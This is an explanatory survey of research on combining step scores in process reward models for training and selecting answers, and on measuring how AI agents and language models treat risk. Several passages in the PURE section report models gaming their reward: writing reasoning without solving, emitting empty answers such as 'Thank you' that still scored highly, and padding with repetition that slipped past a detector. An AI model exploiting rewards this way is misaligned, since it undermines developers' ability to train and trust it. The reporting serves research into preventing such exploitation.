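Ding and colleagues used the minimum step score to compare reward models trained on different labels. Each reward model chose among the same eight answers to each question in four mathematics benchmarks. A separate test measured how well each model located the first error in a solution, using a score that combines accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions.

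| Way of choosing | Average accuracy | Locating the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among the answers | 68.7% | – |
| Math-Shepherd labels | 68.3% | 28.9 |
| PRM800K labels | 69.3% | 56.5 |
| Completers' labels, corrected by Ding and colleagues | 70.1% | 59.1 |
| Perfect choice | 75.7% | – |

Human labels did better than uncorrected labels from a completer, which did slightly worse than a majority vote. The differences are much larger for locating errors than for choosing answers, so a reward model can judge steps poorly and still seem adequate for choosing answers.

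Cheng and colleagues used a softened minimum of the step scores to choose among 1,024 answers per question. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 58.1% for another reward model. On the easier GSM8K problems, the other reward model scored higher, 93.0% to 91.6%. The reward models also differ, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the softened minimum.

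### When the first error decides

The minimum has a stronger justification if one mistake is enough to ruin a solution. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is, and that once a step is wrong, it makes little sense to ask whether the steps that build on it are correct. They therefore judge each prefix, meaning the solution up to a given step, and count it as wrong if it includes the first error.

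They use this idea to train a process reward model from final answers alone. Adding or averaging step scores would spread the blame for a wrong answer equally over all steps, and a completer's labels depend partly on what happens after a step. Instead, their network gives each prefix a probability pₜ of containing an error, and predicts that the whole solution is wrong with probability

Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ is proportional to exp(pₜ/α).

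A small α brings the result close to the largest pₜ, and a large α brings it close to the mean. For five error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the mean is 0.52, and the formula gives 0.63 at α = 1 and 0.80 at α = 0.1. Training adjusts the network until these predictions match the final answers.

Using the maximum itself did not work because the last prefix contains the whole solution. The network could predict the result from that prefix alone, so it learned to give the earlier prefixes a meaningless constant score.

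With a 7-billion-parameter network, the method scored an average of 40.2 at locating errors, against 38.1 for the best of five rivals. With a 3-billion-parameter network, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9. When the reward models chose among 8, 32 or 64 answers, average accuracy was 55.2%, against 54.2% for Ding and colleagues' method and 50.2% for a majority vote. These tests compare ways of training a reward model, so they support the first-error principle more than they support any particular rule for combining finished scores.

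Jia and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, so a first error doesn't always lead to a wrong outcome. First errors predict the outcome even less well for agents that can learn from their mistakes. An agent analysing data may guess a column name wrong, get an error message and then look up the correct name. A strict first-error rule would count this attempt as a failure because of the wrong guess.

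Qiu and colleagues found that reward models made for mathematics penalize recoverable errors heavily. Their own model gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for a recoverable error and 0 for an unrecoverable one. On DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, it scored 40.9% when choosing among 16 answers, compared with 39.8% for a version without the half credit and 38.0% for a majority vote. A mathematics reward model 18 times its size scored 29.1%, and did worse with 16 answers to choose from than with eight.

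### Training on the minimum instead of the sum

A bad rule for combining step scores does more damage when used to train a model than when used to choose among finished answers, because the model learns to produce whatever scores highly. PURE, a method from Cheng and colleagues, uses the lowest step score instead of the usual sum.

An example from training shows why the sum fails. The model wrote three steps of thinking, then six steps of a solution that contained errors. Each step is weighted in training by its credit, which is the sum of its own score and all later scores.

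| Step | Score | Credit with plain sum | Credit with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solution) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solution) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solution) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solution) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solution) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

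With the plain sum, training makes all the thinking steps more likely and all the solution steps less likely, even the two solution steps that scored well. The thinking steps alone add up to 2.71, more than the total for the whole answer, so the model would get a higher reward by stopping after them. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained this way learned to write out their thinking without solving the problem.

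The minimum-form return gives the lowest score to every step up to and including the worst one, and 0 to every step after it. The earlier steps led to the worst one, and the later ones cannot change the minimum. In the example, steps 1 to 7 would get −0.70 and the last two steps would get 0.

To implement this, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

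The training program adds up the transformed scores as usual, without discounting. As the temperature T approaches 0, all the weight falls on the lowest score and the sums become the minimum-form return. The table uses T = 1, which puts the largest penalty on step 5, the first error. At T = 0.1, the setting in the experiments, the first seven steps would each get between −0.58 and −0.66, and the last two would get close to 0.

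PURE takes the lowest step score in each sampled solution and averages these minimums over solutions, so it aims at the expected minimum. As explained earlier, no Markov reward can express that objective, but the transformed scores can approximate it because each one depends on all the other scores in the solution.

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. They compared this with training on verifiable rewards for all the problems, and with training on a mixture of the two, in which only a tenth of the problems had known answers. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, using the best version saved during each training run.

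| Starting model | Before training | Verifiable rewards | PURE | PURE with 10% verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as verifiable rewards, and on one benchmark they reached the same accuracy in only about 30% of the training steps. The mixture of the two did best on all three models. It led verifiable rewards by five points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but 4.5 of those points came from nine extra correct answers on AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 questions. Its smaller leads on the other two models do not depend on AMC23 in the same way.

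The most direct evidence about the rule comes from comparing runs that used the same reward model. Runs that used the plain sum collapsed at training step 25, with or without the verifiable rewards, and by step 80 their average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Runs that used the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

Taking the minimum of the step scores delayed exploitation of the reward model but did not prevent it. At about training step 270, models trained on step scores alone began to give empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you." The reward model gave these answers high scores because it scores each step using only the text up to that point, whether or not anything follows. Also using known answers for a tenth of the problems during training prevented this.

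Training also failed in a run that used the mixture but doubled the step scores. The model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The automatic check passed them, and the reward model's training data had contained no such repetition. Training collapsed within five updates. Marking repetitive answers as wrong helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

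### Length

A sum rises with every additional step that has a positive score. If the five-step solution with the doubtful step gains five trivial steps that score 0.99 each, its sum rises from 4.1 to 9.05. Its mean also rises, from 0.82 to 0.91, because the easy steps dilute the doubtful one. A mean therefore rewards padding with easy steps, though not length itself. The minimum stays at 0.4. If most scores are negative, a sum favours stopping early.

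The product favours short solutions. If each step is 98% likely to be correct, five steps have a product of 0.90 and fifty have a product of 0.36. The lower score is reasonable if every step is a separate chance to go wrong, but a model could raise its score by packing the same reasoning into fewer steps.

Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of packing for a different reason. To reduce noise, training usually subtracts a baseline, such as the average score of other answers to the same prompt. When they subtracted an average step score at every step, an answer with ten steps lost ten times as much as an answer with one, so the model learned to write its whole solution as one step. They fixed this by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum allowed length, which is the same for every answer.

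Answer length affects training even when each answer has only one score. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same weight. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives two versions of the formula. The original divides each answer's contribution by its own length, while a version now common in training software divides by the total number of tokens in the group. If a group consists of a 100-token answer and a 1,000-token answer with equally large weights, the two answers count equally under the original, but the longer one counts ten times as much under the second version.

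| Divide by | Push on each token of the short answer | Push on each token of the long answer | Long answer's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer's own length | 0.01 | 0.001 | 50% |
| All tokens in the group | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 91% |

The original formula reinforces short right answers more per token than long ones, which favours brevity when the model succeeds. But it also penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones, so a model that often fails can drift towards longer wrong answers. Dividing by the group total removes this difference within a group, although long answers then dominate the update. It also gives tokens less weight on prompts with long answers. Dividing by a fixed number weights all tokens equally, both within a group and across prompts.

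Steps can end up with different credit even when one score is spread over all tokens. When several answers begin with the same words, the updates to those words add up. Sullivan and Koller prove that the net effect depends on the average reward of all the answers that share the opening. In one of their examples, six answers have an average reward of 0.42, and three of them share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0. Those three average 0.33, which is below the group's average, so training makes the opening less likely even though it led to the best answer in the group. GRPO thus estimates how well answers with a given opening tend to turn out, much as a completer does. In a training run with groups of six, 99.8% of groups contained answers that shared an opening.

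An opening shared by three answers also gets three times the push, which Sullivan and Koller regard as a flaw. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides the push by the number of answers that share the opening. It raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 48.4% to 55.8% without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and from 53.9% to 57.4% with one. A smaller model gained 1.6 points in one of these settings and lost 0.2 in the other. The change also alters the objective, because the ordinary update estimates average reward partly by counting common openings more often.

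### Agents that take many turns

An agent that repairs software or operates a computer may take dozens of turns before a test shows whether it has succeeded. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) supplements the test result with a score for the quality of the whole trajectory. For each software issue, a language model writes a rubric that covers, for example, which files need changes, what kind of edit to expect and how many steps are reasonable. A reward model then uses the rubric to give the finished trajectory a score s between 0 and 1. The reward is (1 − γ)s if the tests fail and γ + (1 − γ)s if they pass, with γ between ½ and 1. At γ = 0.7, a failure earns at most 0.3 and a success at least 0.7.

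A failed attempt therefore can't outrank a successful one. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so when every attempt in a group passes, small differences in rubric scores count as much as the difference between passing and failing does in a mixed group.

Han and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on tests only | Trained on tests and rubric |
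|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| 30 billion parameters | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% |

The rubric added 2.7 and 2.4 points, or about a dozen issues each, and the agents used about 10% fewer tokens. On the smaller model, more than half of the difference came from avoiding the decline that training on tests alone caused.

Qiu and colleagues instead average the step scores. Half of their reward is this average and half is the final outcome, with the last step's score changed to match the outcome. In a trajectory of ten steps, a failure can then earn at most 0.45 and a success at least 0.55. With 50 steps, the gap shrinks to 0.02, so in long tasks a failure with high step scores can earn almost as much as a success with low ones. The agent trained with this reward scored 78.7% and 64.8% on two data-analysis benchmarks, higher on both than an agent trained on outcomes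 alone. Training on outcomes alone stalled after about 200 training steps, as the agent's answers became less varied.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, compared several rewards for agents that click and type in ordinary computer programs. Their default reward is a judge's score for the whole trajectory plus twice the mean step score, and every step gets the same credit. In a test with presentation software, agents trained on different rewards had these success rates on new tasks:

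| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Automatic rule-based check | 30.4% |
| Judge's verdict, pass or fail | 35.9% |
| Judge's graded score | 33.6% |
| Graded score plus mean step score | 38.8% |

The mean step score added 5.2 points to the graded score. Repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so this single comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Across two models and three kinds of task, the default reward beat the rule-based check by 3.3 points on average, with a standard error of 1.15.

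Wan and colleagues also tried crediting each step separately by adding its own score to the reward for the whole trajectory. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the success rate compared with the default.

| Model | Web browser | Presentations | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 |

Separate credit lowered the first model's average by 3.4 points and left the second's almost unchanged. This may be because the formula gives a step extra credit for its own score but not for its effect on later steps. An action that looks unremarkable but makes the next ten turns easier gets no more separate credit than one that doesn't help later. PURE passes credit back from later steps to earlier ones, but Cheng and colleagues tested it only on mathematics, where it is usually clear whether a step is right.

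## Measuring risk attitudes in trained systems

An agent may learn its training objective imperfectly or pick up habits from its data, so the objective alone doesn't determine how the agent will treat a gamble. Researchers therefore measure an agent's attitude to risk from its choices, mostly with methods that economists developed for people.

### From a list of choices to a certainty equivalent

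The most direct method is a choice list. In the one used by Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a language model chooses between a gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing, with equal chance, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The tokens are imaginary points. The model faces each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times. Suppose it answers as follows:

| Sure amount | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 to 15 |
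|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the sure amount | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

A smooth curve through these percentages crosses 50% at 8 tokens, which is the certainty equivalent. The gamble yields 10 tokens on average, so the model gives up 2 tokens to avoid the risk. Mikaelson and colleagues express this risk premium as (8 − 10)/10 = −20%, so a negative premium means risk aversion.

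Many recent models switch abruptly from the gamble to the sure amount as that amount rises. If a model always chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens and never over a sure 10, its estimated certainty equivalent is 9.5, the midpoint. The benchmark treats 9.5 as risk-neutral because the gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, so a risk-neutral model could choose either option when the sure amount is 10. But a slightly cautious model with a true certainty equivalent of 9.1 would give the same answers.

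One list also can't show why a model is cautious. A certainty equivalent of 8 fits an agent with exponential utility and α = 0.041, an agent with power utility and exponent 0.76, and an agent that follows Buchak's rule with linear utility and r(0.5) = 0.4. Changing the amounts would tell these agents apart. If the gamble pays 200 or nothing, the exponential agent values it at 17 and the other two at 80. If it pays 120 or 100, the Buchak agent still gives up 2 tokens to avoid the risk, while the power-utility agent gives up about 0.1.

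Researchers can instead fit a formula to an agent's choices over several different gambles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses a version of prospect theory with four parameters. The first, σ, is 1 for a risk-neutral agent and lower for a cautious one. The second, γ, is 1 if the agent weights probabilities correctly and lower if it overweights small ones. The other two measure how reliably the agent picks the option the formula ranks higher, one for gains and one for losses.

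Such parameters can depend heavily on the choice of formula. Ge and colleagues' formula gave σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.79 for the people in their study, which suggests mild caution. A more traditional version, with a parameter for loss aversion, fitted the choices about as well but gave σ = 0.04 and γ = 0.13, which would make the same people extremely cautious.

### Small agents with a known objective

When researchers set the training objective themselves, they can check whether the measured risk attitude matches it. Two groups at DeepMind did this with agents that train on many randomly drawn tasks and use memory to work out which option is better during each episode. Both groups controlled the agents' risk attitude with a parameter β, where negative values mean caution.

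In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) trained agents with five values of β from −1 to 1. In each episode, the agents chose between two options for twenty rounds. One option always gave the same reward, while the other's rewards varied around an average with a variance of 0.5. Under exponential utility, the certainty equivalent of the varying option is its average plus β/4, so an agent with β = −1 should accept a sure reward up to 0.25 below that average. In the agents' last-round choices, the smallest sure reward they would accept in place of the gamble mostly rose with β, from below the gamble's average to above it. The cautious agents also chose almost at random over a wide range of sure rewards, which the researchers could not fully explain.

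The agent with β = 0 should have been risk-neutral but was slightly risk-averse, which Delétang and colleagues attribute to random exploration during training. Even a perfect risk-neutral player could look risk-averse in this test, because it gives up on the varying option if early rewards are low and never discovers that this was bad luck. If early rewards are high, it keeps choosing the option and learns its true average.

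Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, ran a test that needs no exploration. The agent sees two urns of ten marbles each, chooses one and receives a random marble from it. The reward is 1 for a green marble, −1 for a red one and 0 for a white one. To make agents cautious, the researchers made bad outcomes more likely during training. Their rule multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(β × the agent's value for it) and rescales the results to sum to one. At β = −1, an urn with five green and five red marbles would produce a green one only 12% of the time. An agent trained with the exact rule would learn to reject any urn of red and green marbles with fewer than nine green ones. In practice, they approximated the rule by drawing several possible outcomes and choosing among them.

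They then offered the agents a choice between an urn of white marbles and each of the 66 possible mixtures. With β = −1, agents chose the white marbles most of the time. As β rose, they chose the mixture more often, especially when its rewards varied a lot. At β = 0 they were nearly, but not exactly, risk-neutral. Exploration cannot explain the gap, since the agents could see every marble. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the cause is noise in the training updates or the tendency of this kind of learning to overestimate values.

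In another version, the agents could not see inside the urns and made twenty draws. One of the urns always held marbles of a single colour. Agents with β of 0 or below always drew from that urn first, because one draw was enough to reveal its contents. An observer who saw only this first choice would call the risk-neutral agent cautious, although it was just collecting information. From about the eighth draw, the agents' choices were stable and followed β.

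Delétang and colleagues also tested agents on a task with many moves. An agent had to cross a grid to collect a reward of 1, while a strong wind often pushed it in a random direction. Each step in water carried a penalty of 1. With β = −0.8 the agent took the longest route, far from the water, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The risk-neutral agent took a middle route, and the most risk-seeking one walked right beside the water. Time in the water increased with β, and the risk-neutral agent had the highest average return.

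### Reasoning models and expected value

Developers don't train general-purpose language models to have a particular attitude to gambles, so researchers compare the models' choices with those of people and of a hypothetical agent that maximises expected payoff. Ge and colleagues did this with 20 models and 360 people. They used three pairs of gambles and varied the order of the options, whether outcomes were framed as gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. Some versions stated the probabilities, while others listed 20 or 100 past outcomes from which the model had to estimate them.

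The three leading reasoning models in the study, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the payoff maximiser. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations below 0.5. People's correlation was 0.14, but Ge and colleagues think this is because the gambles they selected for the study were ones on which people tend to depart from expected payoff. None of the leading models closely resembled people. The highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

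The conversational models often changed their answers when the options swapped places or when losses replaced gains. This makes averages hard to interpret. A model that always picks the first option will choose the gamble half the time across both orders of the options, so it will look indifferent between the two.

Ge and colleagues also found that all the leading models followed expected payoff less closely when they saw past outcomes instead of stated probabilities. The change was moderate for the reasoning models and very large for the conversational ones. Most of the smaller open reasoning models also changed a lot. People, by contrast, followed expected payoff more closely when they saw past outcomes.

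The fitted parameters help to explain the difference between the groups:

| | σ, stated odds | σ, past outcomes | Reliability for gains, stated odds | Reliability for gains, past outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1000 | 460 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 832 | 1000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.57 | 27 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 1.53 | 205 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.98 | 96 | 7 |

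With stated odds, σ is about the same for people and both kinds of model, but the reasoning models apply the formula far more reliably. A reliability of 0.01 means that choices are practically random. GPT-4.1's σ of 1.53 for past outcomes therefore reflects only its choices about losses, and is not evidence that the model seeks risk when it chooses between gains.

Ge and colleagues used open models to compare conversational and reasoning versions from the same family. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose between losses almost at random, with a reliability of 0.01, while the mathematical version had a reliability of 403. The researchers saw similar changes in the larger Qwen3-30B and a smaller change in Olmo-3-7B, and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning makes models behave more like payoff maximisers.

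Ge and colleagues also tested versions saved between the stages of training. Neither preference training nor reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards had a systematic effect. They suspect that the difference comes from the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. If so, reinforcement learning did not make these models risk-neutral about money by maximising their average reward. The models may simply have learned to solve such problems by calculating an expected value.

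Three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for such conclusions. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) instead used a large set of randomly generated gambles. They fitted many kinds of utility function to each model's choices and checked how often the best one predicted its choices between new gambles.

| Model | Type | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | 69.6% |
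| Qwen2.5-7B | base | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematical | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | reasoning | 60.1% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the best utility function for the last model describes very little of its behaviour. Wang and colleagues warn that many earlier studies interpreted such functions without checking how well they fitted. They conclude that instruction-tuned models behave more consistently with utility theory than base models or those trained with human feedback. The comparison with feedback-trained models is doubtful, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model with the best fit, was also trained on human preferences.

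The two studies got different results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ge and colleagues' formula fitted the model's choices between described gambles almost perfectly, but in the other study no utility function predicted more than 74% of its choices between random gambles. The studies also used different prompts and measures of fit, but the clear division between reasoning and conversational models may partly depend on the three pairs.

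### Calculation or preference

Mikaelson and colleagues gave their choice list to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Newer models were also less sensitive to the order and format of the questions. Mikaelson and colleagues think both changes occurred because newer models more often calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is put. In support of this, they found that older models came closer to risk neutrality when they could write out their reasoning or see all eleven sure amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier.

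They then tested four newer models with 37 rewritten versions of the prompt and 31 versions that added an irrelevant detail, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed their choices. Claude Opus 5 was the least stable. Its certainty equivalent varied by about 0.9 tokens even excluding the most extreme fifth of the versions, and changed by 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together. This ranking follows the paper's figures, where higher numbers mean less stability, and contradicts its text, which describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four.

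A model that calculates expected values when the stakes are a few tokens may not do so when they are larger. In another test, the gamble paid either 50% more or 50% less than its average payout, which ranged from $10 to $10 million.

| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about −8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about −5% | about −15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about −5% | about −15% |
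| Claude Sonnet 5 | about −10% | about −24% |

Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutrality throughout. The cautious models' figures rule out exponential utility in dollars. An agent with exponential utility and a premium of −5% at $10 would have an α of about 0.04, and its premium would be −48% at $1,000. Power utility fits better because it gives the same percentage at every scale, but it does not explain why the premium grows.

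The models' caution also depended on who would receive the tokens:

| Model | Itself | A person | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models in this test treated recipients differently, and all five were most cautious on behalf of a person. The other four treated all recipients alike.

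Imaginary tokens have no consequences, so Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that the tokens would determine how much money a person received, how many extra processor cores an AI could use, or how strongly its future answers would be steered towards helpfulness. Of 42 valid comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards caution. But no model gained or lost anything, so this shows that models respond to a description of real stakes, and they may respond differently to real ones.

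The researchers also wrote 13 realistic scenarios. Most models were nearly risk-neutral in most of them, while Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. Some of that caution may have little to do with risk. In one scenario, an AI system chooses between making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and taking an even chance of making 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the sure 14 and wrote that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake. If extra autonomy has no value to the model, turning down the gamble is not evidence of risk aversion.

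In another scenario, a pension fund can earn a sure 5.5% a year for ten years or take an even chance of 12% or 2%. The benchmark counts a certainty equivalent of 7%, the average of the two rates, as risk-neutral. Because growth compounds, a manager who is risk-neutral about the fund's final value would need a sure 8.0% to give up the gamble. A manager who maximises the expected logarithm of the final value is risk-averse about that value and would accept 6.9%, but the benchmark would score this manager as almost exactly neutral.

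A later model, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose, so its certainty equivalent is hard to measure. The benchmark also uses only gambles with equal odds. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that safety researchers may care more about small chances of extreme outcomes, which these gambles do not test.

In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a player sees boxes of two types, guesses which type hides a prize, and decides how much to bet. The guess tests whether the player understands the odds, and the bet separately reflects its attitude to risk. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that language models almost always picked the more likely type. But Claude consistently bet more than 60% of its points and GPT generally bet less than 50%. Their bets varied little with the odds, while people bet more as the odds improved.

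If a winning bet pays even money, a player who maximises expected points should bet as much as the rules allow whenever the odds are favourable. A player with logarithmic utility should bet 20% of its points when six boxes in ten are the more common type, and 80% when nine are. Neither player would bet 60% regardless of the odds. These models could work out the odds but made little use of them in sizing their bets.

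### Does a gamble's utility equal the average utility of its outcomes?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models follow expected utility theory, without assuming any particular utility function. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models to choose between two at a time. They estimated each outcome's utility from these choices. They then added gambles to the options, estimated their utilities the same way, and compared each gamble's utility with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

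In more capable models, the utility of an uncertain outcome was closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. This was also true when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by the chances the model assigned them.

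A model can pass this test without being risk-neutral, because its utility function can be curved. In the same paper, Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve often fitted the utility of different quantities of a good very well. Suppose a model has logarithmic utility for the number of lives saved and considers an even chance of saving 100 or 10,000 people. The average utility of these outcomes equals the utility of saving 1,000 people, so a model that passes the test perfectly would value the gamble the same as saving 1,000 people for certain. The gamble saves 5,050 people on average, so the model would be willing to give up about four fifths of the gamble's expected lives saved to avoid the risk.

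Failing the test is also hard to interpret. As in reward models, the estimated gap between two utilities reflects how consistently the model prefers one outcome to the other, which may not match how much more it values that outcome. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem instead derives utilities from choices between gambles. A model could follow expected utility theory exactly and still fail the test if the utilities estimated from its consistency differ from those derived from its choices between gambles.

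### Perceived danger and stated attitudes

When a task does not state the odds, an agent may be cautious only because it overestimates the danger. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate risk attitude from perceived danger. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through wind, judged how urgently patients needed care, and invested money, with information arriving gradually in each task. Participants rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their choices into five levels of boldness. The researchers then fitted a curve for the boldness expected at each level of perceived danger and used its average height as the measure of risk attitude.

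Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from boldest to most cautious, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The researchers excluded it only after seeing the results, but the match among the other five is unlikely to be luck. If all the rankings were random, the chance that dropping one model would leave three identical rankings would be at most 1 in 2,400. How strongly a model reacted to rising danger was not consistent across tasks.

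This method shows which model is more willing to take risks, but not whether any of them is risk-neutral. The medical task penalized underestimating a patient's urgency more than overestimating it, so even a risk-neutral agent would lean towards caution. The method also relies on the models' own danger ratings, which in the drone task they gave only after the flight. If a rating doesn't reflect what led to the choice, the method can't separate how dangerous the model thought the situation was from how willing it was to take risks.

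A model's reports about itself can differ from its behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied this in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They added directions to the models' internal activations, a technique that can make a behaviour more or less likely, and measured the effect on two questionnaires and two gambling games. Directions derived from descriptions of personality or risk-taking changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but did not change behaviour in any of 40 tests.

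Directions derived from a model's own choices in a game had the opposite effect, changing behaviour in all 16 tests but barely affecting the questionnaire answers. In the other game, their effect was only 7% as large. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore found little sign of a single internal "risk attitude" behind both the questionnaire answers and the choices in games. A questionnaire alone is weak evidence of how a model will gamble, though larger models may differ.

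Questionnaires can mislead by giving risk-neutral answers high scores for risk tolerance. Wang and colleagues used a 13-question test from personal finance, in which one question offers a choice of $1,000 for sure, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. A risk-neutral person would choose the last option because it has the highest expected value, $5,000, but it also gets the highest score for risk tolerance. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe models with average scores as risk-neutral.

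The scores were also easy to change with prompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 44.6 with one that encouraged risk-taking, and 15.9 with one that encouraged caution.

### Choices in sequence

Most of these tests involve a single choice, whereas an agent at work makes many choices whose results add up. Suppose an agent with the power utility that gave a certainty equivalent of 8 in the choice list faces ten such gambles in a row. If it judges each gamble separately, it gives up 20 tokens in total to avoid the risk, but if it judges the total, it gives up only a little over 1, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. The choice list cannot show which way the agent would judge them.

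In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, which *CogBench* (2024) adapted for language models, a player repeatedly chooses whether to pump an imaginary balloon or cash out. Each pump adds to the player's reward, but the player loses everything if the balloon bursts. For the safest balloon, the chance of bursting starts at 1 in 128 and rises with each pump. If the balloon is equally likely to burst at any pump from the first to the 128th, a risk-neutral player who knows this should stop after 64 pumps. A player who doesn't know the odds may stop earlier because they overestimate the danger, so a low number of pumps does not prove risk aversion.

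In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B played a simulated slot machine with a balance of $100 under different betting rules. The game revealed behaviour that a single choice could not show.

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Fixed bet of $70 | 2% |
| Model chooses its bet once, up to $70 | 5% |
| Model chooses a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% |

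The model usually stopped after its first loss when its bet was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change its bet. The researchers conclude that bankruptcies rose because the model could chase its losses. The rules may also account for part of the difference, since a player who loses $70 out of $100 may not have enough left for another bet of the same size.

The longest sequences come from *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which six models played no-limit Texas Hold'em poker in sessions of 100 hands. At tables with six copies of the same model, GPT-5.4 chose to enter about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered between 18% and 23%. These differences were larger than the variation between a model's own sessions. When the six models played each other, four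 hardly changed, but GPT-5.4 entered even more hands and Gemini even fewer.

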